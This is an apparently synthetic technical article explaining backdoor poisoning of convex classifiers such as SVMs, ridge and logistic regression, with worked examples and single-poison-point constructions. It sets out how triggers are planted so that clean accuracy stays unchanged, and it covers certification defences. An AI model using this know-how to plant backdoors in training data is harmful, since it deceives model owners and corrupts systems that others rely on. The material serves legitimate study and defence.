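# Backdoor attacks on linear and kernel classifiers, and what they show about neural networks

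## Backdoor poisoning and the four convex classifiers

A backdoor attack corrupts a machine-learning model through its training data, so that the model works normally unless its input contains a pattern the attacker chose. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) illustrates this with a spam filter. The owner trains the filter on emails that people have labeled as spam or not spam. An attacker takes ordinary spam messages, adds a small mark to each one (such as a special character or an invisible pixel), labels them "not spam" and gets them into the training set. The filter learns to associate the mark with legitimate mail. The attacker can then get most spam through by adding the same mark, while the filter handles everyone else's mail as well as before. The owner is unlikely to notice, because they check the filter on ordinary mail.

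The mark is the trigger, and the label the attacker wants marked messages to receive, here "not spam", is the target class. The poison share φ is the fraction of the training set that the attacker has altered or added, so 50 doctored emails in a set of 1,000 make φ = 0.05. The trigger strength α is the size of the change the trigger makes to an input, and it can differ between training and use. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, point out that an attacker can freely choose the strength in training, but circumstances limit it in use, for example because a sticker on a stop sign can only be so big.

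An input is a vector x of p numbers with a label of +1 or −1. In the version that Flynn and colleagues analyse, the attacker takes examples from the −1 class amounting to a share φ of the whole training set, replaces each x with x + αv, where v is a unit vector, and changes the label to +1. Manoj and Blum also require that the trigger, which may be visible, not change the input's true label, so spam with the trigger added is still spam.

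Backdoor attacks are evaluated by clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on test inputs without the trigger, and a successful attack leaves it roughly unchanged. The attack success rate is usually the share of triggered test inputs from classes other than the target that the classifier assigns to the target class. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the attacker's goal over triggered inputs from every class, including the target class. On a balanced two-class problem, a perfect classifier that ignored the trigger would score 0% under the usual definition and 50% under this one. This difference hardly matters when the rate is close to 100%, but it does when an attack is only partly successful.

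The neural-network version of the attack dates from 2017, when *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered a user who outsources training and accepts the finished network if it scores well on held-out data. Gu and colleagues built a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed limit sign. They also showed that a network could reliably recognise a trigger as ordinary as a yellow Post-it note while losing less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. The backdoor survived when they retrained the US network on Swedish signs, and the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. Their attacker may tamper with any part of training, but they mainly poisoned the training set, and work on simpler classifiers has kept that method.

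Poisoning without triggers is older than backdoor poisoning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces it to attacks on worm detection in 2006 and spam filtering in 2008. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used it in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* to raise the error rate of support vector machines, a standard classifier of the time. The two lines of research joined around 2021, when Manoj and Blum worked out conditions under which a linear classifier can acquire a backdoor. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) then measured how fast simple classifiers learn one in *Backdoor Learning Curves*.

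### Attacks that resemble a backdoor

Error-raising poisoning has no trigger and aims to make the model worse on ordinary inputs. Spammers can do this to the spam filter by loading their messages with words that are common in legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on those messages misclassifies ordinary mail. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, call such attacks indiscriminate. Anyone who checks accuracy on held-out data can see the damage, whereas a backdoor is designed to pass that check.

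An attacker may instead want the model to get one known input wrong, such as a particular email. That attacker poisons the training data and leaves the email unchanged, so there is no pattern that could be added to other emails to make the model get them wrong too. These attacks are hard to analyse even for a linear classifier. Gupta, Prabhu S and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that working out how much poisoning the answer on a given test point can withstand is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

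Adversarial examples are small changes to inputs that make a model err without any poisoning of its training, and NIST classes their use as an evasion attack. A sticker on a stop sign can cause an error through either an adversarial example or a backdoor. To attack an honestly trained network, the attacker has to compute a sticker that exploits an existing weakness. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks the sticker first and has the network learn to respond to it. Gu and colleagues note that this freedom allows a less noticeable sticker. However, backdoor poisoning requires control over training data as well as over the inputs that the model later sees.

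### One training problem, four classifiers

A linear classifier gives each input a score, the weighted sum w·x, and answers +1 if the score is zero or more and −1 otherwise. Multiplying the score by the true label y gives the margin, m = y(w·x), which is positive when the answer is right and large when it is right by a long way. Training picks the weights w that minimise

(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ w·xᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

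where n is the number of training examples. The first part is the average loss, a measure of how badly the weights do on the training data. The second part, the ridge penalty, grows with the squared length of w, and the regularisation strength λ fixes how much it counts. A large λ keeps the weights small, which limits how sharply the score can react to any one feature of the input.

The choice of L decides which classifier comes out. The hinge loss gives the linear support vector machine (SVM), the log loss gives logistic regression, and the squared loss gives the ridge classifier, which is ordinary ridge regression run on labels of +1 and −1 as if they were quantities. This is what each loss amounts to at four values of the margin:

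| Classifier | Loss L(m) | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | max(0, 1 − m) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Ridge classifier | ½(1 − m)² | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

In the last column, the example has a margin of 3, so it is well on the correct side of the boundary. It has no effect on the SVM, and its log loss is close to zero. But its squared loss is as large as that of a misclassified example with a margin of −1, because the squared loss penalizes any distance from the label, including overshooting. So a poisoned example that a strong trigger has already moved far onto the correct side keeps pulling on the ridge classifier's weights, while it barely affects those of the other two.

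Papers define λ differently, so their values need converting before they can be compared. Peinemann and colleagues write the SVM problem as ½‖w‖² plus C times the summed hinge loss, so a large C means weak regularisation. Dividing by Cn gives the averaged form, with λ = 1/(Cn). The journal version of *Backdoor learning curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) sets λ = 1/C, which goes with a summed loss. With 1,500 training examples, λ = 1 on that scale equals λ = 1/1,500 on the averaged scale.

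The kernel SVM is the one member of the family that can draw a curved boundary between classes. At its optimum the linear SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of some of the training examples (the support vectors, which sit at a margin of 1 or less), so its score for a new input depends only on the inner products between that input and those examples. The kernel SVM swaps the inner product for another measure of similarity. The usual choice is the radial basis function, or RBF, kernel:

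k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

Two identical inputs have similarity 1, and the value falls towards 0 as they move apart. The parameter γ sets the width, since similarity drops to about 0.37 at a distance of 1/√γ. A large γ makes each support vector matter only in its own neighbourhood, and the boundary can bend around single points. A small γ spreads the influence of each one so widely that the classifier behaves almost like a linear one. (Biggio and colleagues put γ/2 in the exponent, so their γ is twice this one.)

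In images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a trigger that covers a 3 × 3 patch changes nine pixels by at most 1 each, so the squared distance between an image and its triggered copy is at most 9. Cinà and colleagues tried values of γ between 0.0005 and 0.05 on such images. At γ = 0.0005 the two images have a similarity of at least 0.996, so the classifier can barely distinguish them. At γ = 0.05 the similarity can fall to 0.64, which lets the classifier treat them much more differently.

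### One solution or many

A function F is convex if, for any two points w and w′ and any t between 0 and 1, F(tw + (1−t)w′) is no greater than tF(w) + (1−t)F(w′). This means the straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum is therefore global, because if some distant point were lower, a short step along the line towards it would already reduce F. The three losses are convex in the margin, and the margin is linear in w, so the whole training objective is convex in w. The same is true of the kernel SVM. Its boundary may curve in input space, but its score is linear in a larger set of features that the kernel defines implicitly, and training is the same problem in those features.

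Convexity alone doesn't guarantee a unique solution. If a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image, its weight has no effect on the average loss and could take any value. The ridge penalty removes this ambiguity. Because (λ/2)‖w‖² curves upwards in every direction, the objective at the midpoint between two different weight vectors w and w′ is lower than the average of its values at the two vectors, by at least (λ/8)‖w − w′‖². If two different vectors both reached the minimum, the objective at their midpoint would be below the minimum, which is impossible. So for any λ above zero there is exactly one solution, and its weight on the always-black pixel is zero. The intercept, a constant that many versions add to the score, is a minor exception. Flynn and Granziol, in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025), leave it out of the penalty for the ridge classifier, where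 the solution is still unique. An SVM with an unpenalised intercept still has a unique w but can have a range of equally good intercepts.

Neural networks lack this property. Exchanging two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Averaging the two sets of weights generally gives a worse network, which could not happen if the training loss were convex. Gu and colleagues note that the training problem is hard to solve optimally and that practitioners rely on heuristics that need a lot of computation. Two runs on the same data from different starting weights can produce different networks, so a comparison of a clean network with a poisoned one mixes the effect of the poison with chance. Flynn and colleagues averaged 25 runs to get steady curves for ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers. With a convex classifier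 and a ridge penalty, an analyst can solve the training problem once with the poisoned examples and once without, and attribute the whole difference to the poison.

### The case for studying them

In one sentence of the 2022 preprint, Cinà and colleagues explain that they chose these four classifiers because industry uses them broadly, as they need little computation, give excellent results and are easy to interpret. The 2024 version omits the point about computation and limits the claim of excellent results to smaller datasets. Both versions cite Suya and colleagues for the industrial use, which that paper's introduction asserts without usage figures. Suya and colleagues add that simple models are easy to debug and match or beat deep networks in many applications.

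These claims could be wrong or only partly true. Cinà and colleagues trained their classifiers directly on pixels only for handwritten digits. For the two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, they first passed the images through AlexNet, a pretrained neural network, and fitted the convex classifier to its outputs. The excellent results on photographs are therefore partly due to the network. Researchers often use a convex head on a frozen network, which is itself a reason to care about convex classifiers, but the arrangement also makes the classifier harder to interpret. A linear classifier on pixels has one weight per pixel, so a heavy weight in the corner where the trigger sits is easy to see, whereas the weights of a convex head apply to the network's internal features, which have no such obvious meaning.

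Theorists instead study these classifiers because they can be analysed exactly. Flynn and Granziol call their results on ridge regression a tractable framework, meaning that they can write the trained classifier's score as a formula in quantities such as the poison share and the regularisation strength. Suya and colleagues say that poisoning is still not fully understood even for simple convex models, and Peinemann and colleagues say much the same about backdoors in linear models. It makes sense to start where proofs are feasible. However, at least the sharpest formulas rely on idealised data. Flynn and colleagues assume that the inputs of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that both clouds have the same shape, which is only approximately true of real images.

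Most of this work assumes that what holds for a convex classifier also holds for neural networks. If it does not, the exact results remain correct but apply only to spam filters and convex heads. To support this assumption, Flynn and colleagues reran their experiment on ResNet-18. They saw the same three effects that they had derived for the convex case and took this as evidence of universality, although the test used one architecture and two classes of CIFAR-10. Peinemann and colleagues extended their proof from linear models to networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. However, one of the measures that Cinà and colleagues use, the change in a classifier's weights as it learns the backdoor, is defined only for convex models, because the effect of a weight in a deep network depends on its layer. They leave the non-convex case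 as an unsolved problem.

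## How a linear classifier learns a trigger, and when it has room for one

A linear classifier learns a backdoor by putting weight on the features that the trigger changes. A two-feature example with invented data, small enough to solve by hand, illustrates how this happens and when it fails.

Feature 1 equals the true label, +1 or −1. Feature 2 is 0 on all clean data, like a pixel that is black in every image. The attacker takes negative examples making up 10% of the training set (the poison share φ = 0.1), sets their feature 2 to the trigger strength t, and relabels them as positive. In this example, t is the same in training and in use.

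An input's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Every clean example has a margin of w₁, whichever class it belongs to. A poisoned example scores −w₁ + t·w₂, and its false label calls for a score of +1. A ridge classifier therefore minimises

0.9(1 − w₁)² + 0.1(1 + w₁ − t·w₂)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

This is twice the ridge objective given earlier, so it has the same solution.

There are two ways to shrink the middle term. Lowering w₁ makes the poisoned examples look less negative, but it worsens the fit to the other 90% of the data. Raising w₂ does nothing to the clean examples, because their feature 2 is 0, and costs only the penalty. When λ is small, w₂ does nearly all the work. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

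w₂ = φt(1 + w₁) / (φt² + λ)

(1 + λ)w₁ = 1 − 2φ + φt·w₂

and these two equations produce the following solutions at φ = 0.1:

| t | λ | w₁ | w₂ | Score of a triggered negative | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.79 | +0.82 | works |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | +0.10 | works |
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.13 | −0.28 | fails |
| 3 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.23 | +0.25 | works |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.64 | −0.64 | fails |

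Clean examples are on the correct side in every row, because w₁ is always positive. An owner who checked only clean accuracy would see 100% each time.

Substituting the formula for w₂ into the score −w₁ + t·w₂ gives

score of a triggered negative = (φt² − λw₁) / (φt² + λ)

The denominator is always positive, so the attack works exactly when

φt² > λw₁

The left side is the effect of the poisoned examples. It grows in proportion to their share of the data and to the square of the trigger strength t, because a larger t makes each poisoned example raise w₂ more during training and makes each unit of w₂ add more to the score when the trigger is used. On the right, λ penalizes weight on the trigger, and w₁ is the evidence that the trigger has to overcome, since an ordinary negative scores −w₁.

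The last row of the table has a w₂ almost as large as the first row's, but the attack fails because a trigger of strength 0.1, with a weight of 1.64, changes the score by only 0.16. A large weight on a trigger feature is therefore not enough for a working backdoor.

Strong regularisation does not guarantee safety either. The attack works when t·w₂ exceeds w₁, and solving for the weights turns this condition into φt² > λ(1 − 2φ)/(1 − φ + λ). With t = 1, the attack stops working once λ passes about 0.13. But the right-hand side never exceeds 1 − 2φ, which is 0.8 here, so any trigger with t above about 2.83 works at every level of regularisation. A very large λ shrinks both weights towards zero together, but the sign of the score depends only on their ratio.

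The failed attack also reduces w₁ more than the successful one. With no poison, w₁ would be 1/(1 + λ), or 0.99 at λ = 0.01 and 0.50 at λ = 1. The poison lowers these to 0.97 and 0.41. A large penalty keeps w₂ small, so the poisoned examples act like ordinary mislabelled negatives and pull w₁ towards zero. With a small penalty, w₂ can grow to fit the poisoned labels, and the rest of the classifier barely changes.

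### The same shift for every input

In a linear model, adding the trigger αv to an input x changes the score from w·x to w·x + α(w·v), and the change does not depend on x. In the two-feature example, the trigger adds t·w₂ to the scores of both negative and positive inputs, so the positive inputs, already on the positive side of the boundary, move further from it.

So one trigger cannot make a linear classifier swap classes A and B. If A has positive scores and B negative ones, sending A to B requires a negative shift and sending B to A requires a positive one, but a trigger shifts every score by the same amount. An attacker who wants both changes needs two triggers. The second can be the first with its sign reversed, if inputs allow negative values. In the example at t = 1 and λ = 0.01, subtracting the pattern from a positive input gives a score of 0.97 − 1.79 = −0.82. The attacker gets this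 second backdoor without poisoning any positive examples.

An SVM with an RBF kernel escapes the limit, because the trigger's effect on its score depends on the input. Suppose the attacker also poisons positives, giving them the trigger and the label −1. There are now four groups of points: (1, 0) labelled positive, (−1, 0) labelled negative, (1, t) labelled negative and (−1, t) labelled positive. No straight line separates the two labels. But put one kernel function on each group, with the sign of its label, and the score becomes the product of two factors. One depends on feature 1 and is positive for positive inputs and negative for negative ones. The other depends on feature 2 and changes sign when the trigger is present. The result has the right sign at all four points, and its size at each of them is

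(1 − e^(−4γ)) · (1 − e^(−γt²))

This is above zero for any γ and any nonzero t, so an RBF kernel can always represent the swap. Whether training finds it depends on how large the coefficients must be. At t = 1 the size is 0.62 for γ = 1 but only 0.00039 for γ = 0.01, so the wider kernel would need coefficients about 1,600 times as large to reach the same scores. The penalty on weights discourages such large coefficients, so a kernel SVM with a small γ behaves like a linear model here too.

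### Memorisation capacity

The trigger in the example works because feature 2 is an unused direction, along which clean data are always zero. Manoj and Blum defined a measure of the spare room that such a direction leaves, and it applies to any class of classifiers.

Memorisation capacity is defined for a class of classifiers, such as all the linear ones, a distribution of clean data, and a classifier h* in the class that labels those data correctly. It is the largest number of non-overlapping sets of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, with one label per set, without changing its labels on clean data. That is, for every assignment of labels to the sets, some classifier in the class gives each set its assigned label and agrees with h* on clean data with probability 1. Clean data fall in these sets with probability 0, since otherwise assigning a set the wrong label would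 cause errors on clean data. The capacity is at least zero and at most the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

A backdoor attacker creates a set of inputs by adding the trigger to every input outside the target class. Manoj and Blum proved that a successful backdoor attack exists if the class of classifiers can memorise at least one such set, using a trigger available to the attacker, and that otherwise no attack meets their criteria. A memorisation capacity of k lets the attacker run k attacks at once, each with its own trigger and target class. In their model, the attacker knows the distribution of clean data and the correct classifier. The learner picks any classifier with the fewest training errors, and the attack has to work however much clean data the learner collects.

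If clean data with d features lie in an s-dimensional subspace and h* separates the classes with some margin, the capacity of linear classifiers is at least d − s. Adding weight to h* along each of the d − s unused directions doesn't change the scores of clean inputs, because they have no component along those directions. If the added weight is large enough, a trigger along one of these directions outweighs the highest score that clean data can reach, so the trigger's sign determines the label. The two-feature example has d = 2 and s = 1, so there is room for one backdoor. A set of 784-pixel images in which 100 pixels are always black has room for at least 100.

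By contrast, Manoj and Blum showed that the capacity is zero for half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin when the clean data fill a closed, bounded convex region without gaps, meaning that every small ball within it has some probability. Any other half-space disagrees with h* on a wedge between the two boundaries. The wedge has volume, so some clean data fall in it and the other half-space misclassifies them.

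This result applies only when triggered inputs stay within the region that clean data fill, and it rules out only attacks that can be made to succeed arbitrarily often with arbitrarily little effect on clean inputs. Suppose feature 2 in the example varied evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 on clean data, so no direction was unused. With t = 1 and λ = 0.01, a triggered negative would still score about +0.77 on average, and every clean input would still be classified correctly. The trigger succeeds because it lies far outside the range of the clean data.

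More flexible classifiers can have nonzero capacity even when the inputs fill the whole space. Manoj and Blum give the example of inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and classifiers that can switch sign up to d times over that interval. If the true labels switch only s times, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. The classifier can use two spare switches to flip its answer at a single point, which has probability zero, and flip it back. With one true switch and five allowed, it can memorise two points. This kind of capacity comes from being able to change the answer around individual points, which a kernel SVM with a large γ can do but a linear classifier cannot.

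### How many poisoned examples, and along which direction

When there is room for a backdoor, the number of poisoned examples that Manoj and Blum's attack needs is of the order of

(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The size of the clean training set does not appear. Since some classifier in the class fits both the clean and the poisoned examples perfectly, a learner that minimises training errors will make none on the poisoned ones. Those are a random sample of triggered inputs, so a classifier that gives all of them the attacker's label will, with high probability, do the same for nearly all the others. How large the sample must be depends on how rich the class is and not on what else is in the training set.

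A linear classifier with an intercept on 57 features has a VC dimension of 58. Ignoring constants and the small logarithm, an attack that is allowed to fail on up to 5% of triggered inputs needs 58/0.05 = 1,160 poisoned examples. That is about 12% of a training set of 10,000, but about 0.01% of a training set of ten million.

The argument depends on a learner that fits everything it can. A ridge classifier with a fixed λ on the averaged loss behaves differently, because the condition φt² > λw₁ depends on the poison share φ, not the number of poisoned examples. At t = 1 and λ = 0.01 the attack needs a share of just under 1%, so 100 poisoned examples are barely enough in a training set of 10,000 and far too few in one of 100,000. If the owner instead fixes C, as much software does, then λ = 1/(Cn) falls as the training set grows. With P poisoned examples, φ is P/n, so the n cancels and the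 condition becomes Pt² > w₁/C, which again depends on the number of poisoned examples. The two conventions describe the same family of classifiers, but if the owner adds clean data and leaves the setting alone, the attack needs more poisoned examples under a fixed λ and the same number under a fixed C.

The attacker does not need to know which directions are unused, because in high dimensions a random direction is usually good enough. A random vector of length 1 in d dimensions has a component of length about √(s/d) inside the s-dimensional subspace that holds the data. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is 0.1. If this component is smaller than the margin γ of the correct classifier, the trigger does not change the true label of any clean input, and almost all of its length lies in unused directions. Manoj and Blum proved that this works with probability 1 − δ when d is at least of the order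 of s·log(s/δ)/γ². Manoj (2025) improved the requirement to (s + log(1/δ))/γ² in his doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*. For s = 100 and δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, this reduces the required number of dimensions by a factor of about nine.

### When a limit on the weights leaves no room

All these attacks rely on the learner being free to use large weights, but Manoj and Blum also analysed a learner whose weights are limited. Suppose a linear classifier can separate the clean data with margin γ, meaning that every point lies at least γ from the boundary. A weight vector of length 1/γ is then enough to give every clean example a score of at least 1 in the correct direction. The learner uses no vector longer than 1/γ, and counts any training example that scores less than 1 in the direction of its label as an error. The attacker may use only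 triggers of length γ or less. Manoj and Blum showed that, once there are enough clean and poisoned examples, no permitted weight vector fits all of them.

Suppose a linear classifier whose weight vector w has length at most 1/γ met the requirements on the training examples. With enough examples, it would also meet them on most new inputs, so there would be some negative input x with w·x ≤ −1 whose triggered version scores at least +1. The trigger would have to raise the score by at least 2. A trigger of length γ can do that only if w has length at least 2/γ, which is twice the limit.

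In the two-feature example, the clean data have γ = 1, so the learner may use a weight vector of length up to 1. Fitting the poisoned examples at t = 1 as well takes w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, a vector of length 2.24. A ridge penalty also limits the length, but it discourages long vectors without forbidding them. At λ = 0.01 the ridge classifier's weight vector had length 2.04 and the classifier learned the backdoor, while at λ = 1 the length was only 0.43 and it did not.

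Under this theorem, the learner can tell that something is wrong, because training leaves some errors where clean data would have left none. The theorem does not guarantee that the resulting classifier ignores the trigger. Detection also requires clean data that a linear classifier separates perfectly with a known margin. Real data sets usually contain noise, so some training errors are normal even without an attack.

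Manoj and Blum extended the idea to a learner who knows the whole set of triggers the attacker might use. The learner minimises the worst-case error, counting an example as wrong if any trigger in the set would change its label. If the minimum error is low, the classifier resists every trigger in the set, but if it is high, the learner should reject the training data. This works for any class in which the worst-case error has a finite VC dimension, which is at most d + 1 for linear classifiers and symmetric convex sets of triggers. The method assumes the learner can list the possible triggers, which is hard because the attacker chooses the trigger.

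### One poisoned point, for an attacker who knows everything

The 1,160 poisoned examples calculated above would be hard to hide in a small data set. If there is no limit on the size of a poisoned example, one can be enough. Hoang (2024) proved in *The poison of dimensionality* that, for linear and logistic regression, a single point can make training return any weight vector the attacker wants, including one with a backdoor.

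Training stops at weights where the gradients of all the examples' losses sum to zero. In linear regression, an example's gradient is its prediction error times its input. The attacker picks target weights w, sums the gradients of the clean examples at w, and adds a poisoned point whose gradient g is the negative of that sum. The point has input x = g and label w·g − 1, so its prediction error at w is exactly 1 and its gradient is g. All the gradients now sum to zero at w, and since the loss is convex, w is a minimum. Logistic regression allows a similar construction.

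This attacker has to know every clean training example, because an error in the sum of the clean gradients would move the minimum. The poisoned point also has to be as long as that sum, which can be far longer than any real input. Hoang notes that bounding the inputs, for example by limiting pixel values to between 0 and 255, is enough to stop the construction.

Hoang's main theorem covers learners that limit each example's influence by clipping large gradients or replacing their average with a median. With H honest examples and P poisoned ones, the attacker can still make any target weights a resting point of training if the model has at least 169H²/P² parameters. At one poisoned example per 100 honest ones, that is about 1.7 million parameters. This works because, in high dimensions, the gradients of honest examples point in nearly unrelated directions and mostly cancel, while the attacker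 can align all the poisoned ones. The theorem assumes honest inputs with no preferred direction, which real data do not satisfy. It also doesn't show that training will reach the target weights, only that it will stay there if it does. Still, in the simplest version of this attack, the poisoned inputs come from the same distribution as the honest ones and can be told apart only by their labels.

### One poisoned point, without seeing the data

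Peinemann and colleagues removed the need to know the training data. The first version of their paper, *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample* (2025), required the attacker to know the mean and variance of the clean data along one direction. In the 2026 revision, which also covers ReLU networks, the attacker picks a direction at random and needs to know the training algorithm, the number of training examples n, the regularisation setting C, the length R of the longest clean input and a bound B on the size of the classifier's scores.

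The simplest case is a linear SVM and an attacker who does know an unused direction. Let u be a vector of length 1 along it, and let the poisoned point be ru, with label +1. Split the weight vector into βu and a part at right angles to u. The clean examples have no component along u, so their losses depend only on the other part. The poisoned point's score is βr, which depends only on β. The squared length of the weight vector is the sum of the squared lengths of the two parts. The SVM objective therefore falls apart into two problems that have nothing to do with each other: the ordinary problem on the clean data, and

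½β² + C·max(0, 1 − βr)

While βr is below 1, raising β increases the penalty at rate β and reduces the loss at rate Cr. So β rises until it reaches Cr or βr reaches 1, whichever comes first. If r > 1/√C, βr reaches 1 first, and the poisoned point ends up with a score of exactly 1. This condition on r is Peinemann and colleagues' bound. It is closely related to the condition from the two-feature example. One poisoned point among n has φ = 1/n, and 1/C equals λn, so r > 1/√C is the same as φr² > λ.

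To use the backdoor, the attacker multiplies the poisoned point by B and adds it to an input. This raises the score by at least B, and no clean score is below −B, so the resulting score is never negative. A poisoned point whose length r is less than 1/√C still has a positive score, Cr², and the attacker can compensate with a larger trigger at test time.

The same split explains why clean behaviour does not change. One of the two problems is the one the learner would have solved without the poison, so the poisoned model gives every clean input the same score as the clean model. No test on clean data can reveal this backdoor. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding to their data a feature that was zero on every clean example. On 100 random test inputs, the predictions of the clean and poisoned models matched to two decimal places in every setting. However, an owner who looks at that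 feature will see the poisoned point at once, because it is the only training example with a nonzero value there.

### Why the required size grows with the data

When every direction is in use, clean examples can resist. Suppose the trained SVM gave the poisoned point a score below 1. The point would then pull the weights in its own direction with a force of Cr². The penalty pulls back with a force of less than 1. Each clean example can also pull back, by at most C times the inner product between it and the poisoned point. If τ is the largest cosine, ignoring sign, of the angle between the poisoned point and any clean example, this inner product is at most τRr. In the worst case all n clean examples pull against the poison together, and the total resistance is 1 + CnτRr. The poison wins if

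Cr² > 1 + CnτRr

A classifier that gave the poisoned point a score below 1 could not then be optimal, so training has to end with a score of at least 1. Solving for r gives

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

When the direction is unused, τ is zero and the formula reduces to 1/√C. Otherwise the term nτR soon dominates, and the required length grows roughly in proportion to the number of clean examples. A random direction keeps τ small because, in high dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to any given input. But τ falls only in proportion to about one over the square root of the number of features, and a large training set easily outweighs this reduction.

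The bound is large for Spambase, a data set of emails described by 57 features, mostly word counts. Peinemann and colleagues trained on about 2,000 of these emails. For τ to hold for all of them with 99% probability, it has to be about 0.56, which makes nτR more than 1,000 times the length of the longest clean email vector.

The bound is so large because it assumes that every clean example counteracts the poison as strongly as its angle could allow. In an SVM, only examples with a margin below 1 affect the weights, and the effects of examples on opposite sides of the random direction partly cancel. A poison point much shorter than the bound may therefore succeed, although the theorem does not guarantee it.

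The theorem also doesn't cover clean accuracy when the direction is in use. For that case, Peinemann and colleagues adapted an earlier statistical result that compares the trained classifier with the best possible one. The expected gap between them on clean data is at most n/(n − 1) times the gap on data that include the poison, a factor of 1.0005 for 2,000 examples. This helps only if the gap on the poisoned data is small, which is not the case when a linear model fits the task badly. The result also assumes that each training example is poisoned with probability 1/n, rather than exactly one being poisoned, so the training set contains no poison about 37% of the time. Peinemann and colleagues point out that raising the probability to k/n brings the chance of at least one poisoned example close to 1 − e^(−k), or 95% for k = 3, and barely changes the factor.

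### The experiments on linear models

Peinemann and colleagues trained linear SVMs and ridge regressors with standard software at C = 1 and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. The classification tasks included detecting spam in Spambase and recognising phishing websites from 30 attributes. For regression, they predicted the severity of Parkinson's patients' motor symptoms from voice recordings and the age of abalone shellfish from body measurements. They inserted one poisoned point each time.

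In classification, every test input with the trigger received the attacker's label. Clean performance did not get significantly worse, though it dropped modestly in some cases. The poisoned points were also much shorter than the theory requires. For Spambase, the Parkinson's data and CIFAR-10, where a ReLU network was trained to tell vehicles from animals, they were no longer than the longest clean example. The trigger added at test time was also within that length for Spambase, but it was about four times that length for CIFAR-10.

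Lying within the radius is weak evidence that a point looks normal. A single extreme example sets the radius, so a poisoned point can lie within it and still have a larger norm than nearly all the clean data. Its direction is also random, unlike that of real emails or voice recordings.

Regression is harder for the attacker because the model has to output a particular number, not just a positive score. The attacker therefore has to adjust the size of the trigger for each input, and calculating it exactly requires querying the poisoned model. Peinemann and colleagues also tried attackers who could query the model only once, or not at all, and who used the known labels of the test inputs in place of the model's predictions. These attackers were less precise, but their error fell as the poisoned point got longer, since the model then fitted that point's label more closely, and as the model's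 ordinary predictions improved.

Peinemann and colleagues leave two problems to future work: closing the gap between the provable sizes and those that work in practice, and evading detectors. They did not test whether a defence would find the poisoned point. They suggest that text and video may offer attackers many random directions that still look plausible, so that an ordinary outlier check would miss the poison, but none of their experiments used such data.

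## What convexity lets an analyst compute

Solving two equations gave the weights in the two-feature example. The weights of a classifier for 784-pixel images satisfy at least 784 known equations, too many to solve by hand. An analyst can still differentiate these equations to work out how the weights respond to poison without retraining the model.

Let F(w) be the training objective, the average loss plus the ridge penalty. At the trained weights w* its gradient is zero:

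∇F(w*) = 0

Because F is convex and includes a ridge penalty, no other weights satisfy this equation. Now suppose F also depends on a number s that the attacker controls, such as the brightness of one pixel in a poisoned image or the weight that training gives to a poisoned example. Each value of s has its own solution w*(s), and the gradient is zero at all of them. So when s changes, its direct effect on the gradient and the effect of the moving weights must cancel:

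∂(∇F)/∂s + H · dw*/ds = 0

dw*/ds = −H⁻¹ · ∂(∇F)/∂s

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F with respect to the weights. If the loss has a second derivative, H has an inverse, because the ridge penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction. The right-hand side depends only on the current model, so the analyst can compute it without retraining.

The Hessian measures the curvature of the training objective, and poisoned points move the weights less along directions of high curvature. Curvature is high along directions in which the clean data vary, because changing the weights there raises the loss on those data. Along a direction the clean data don't use, only the penalty contributes curvature, so the weight change is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the penalty strength. A weakly regularised classifier therefore easily learns a trigger on an unused feature.

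### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An attacker who wants the best possible poison has to anticipate how the learner will react to it. With D for the clean data and P for the poison, the attacker's problem is:

choose P to maximise A(w*), where w* is the w that minimises F(w; D ∪ P)

The function A measures the attacker's success. In error-raising poisoning, it is the loss on clean held-out data. In a backdoor attack, it is higher when the model has a low loss on both clean inputs and triggered inputs that carry the target label. Many backdoor attackers never solve this optimization problem. They pick a trigger, relabel some examples that contain it, and rely on training to link the trigger to the target label.

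Two-level problems are NP-hard in general, even when both levels are linear, as Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) note in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. A convex learner helps because its optimality conditions can replace the inner problem, leaving a single optimisation with extra constraints. Gosch and colleagues did this for the kernel SVM and turned the result into a mixed-integer linear program, for which fast commercial solvers exist. The solver then checks whether any permitted change to the data could flip the prediction on a given input, and certifies the prediction if none could.

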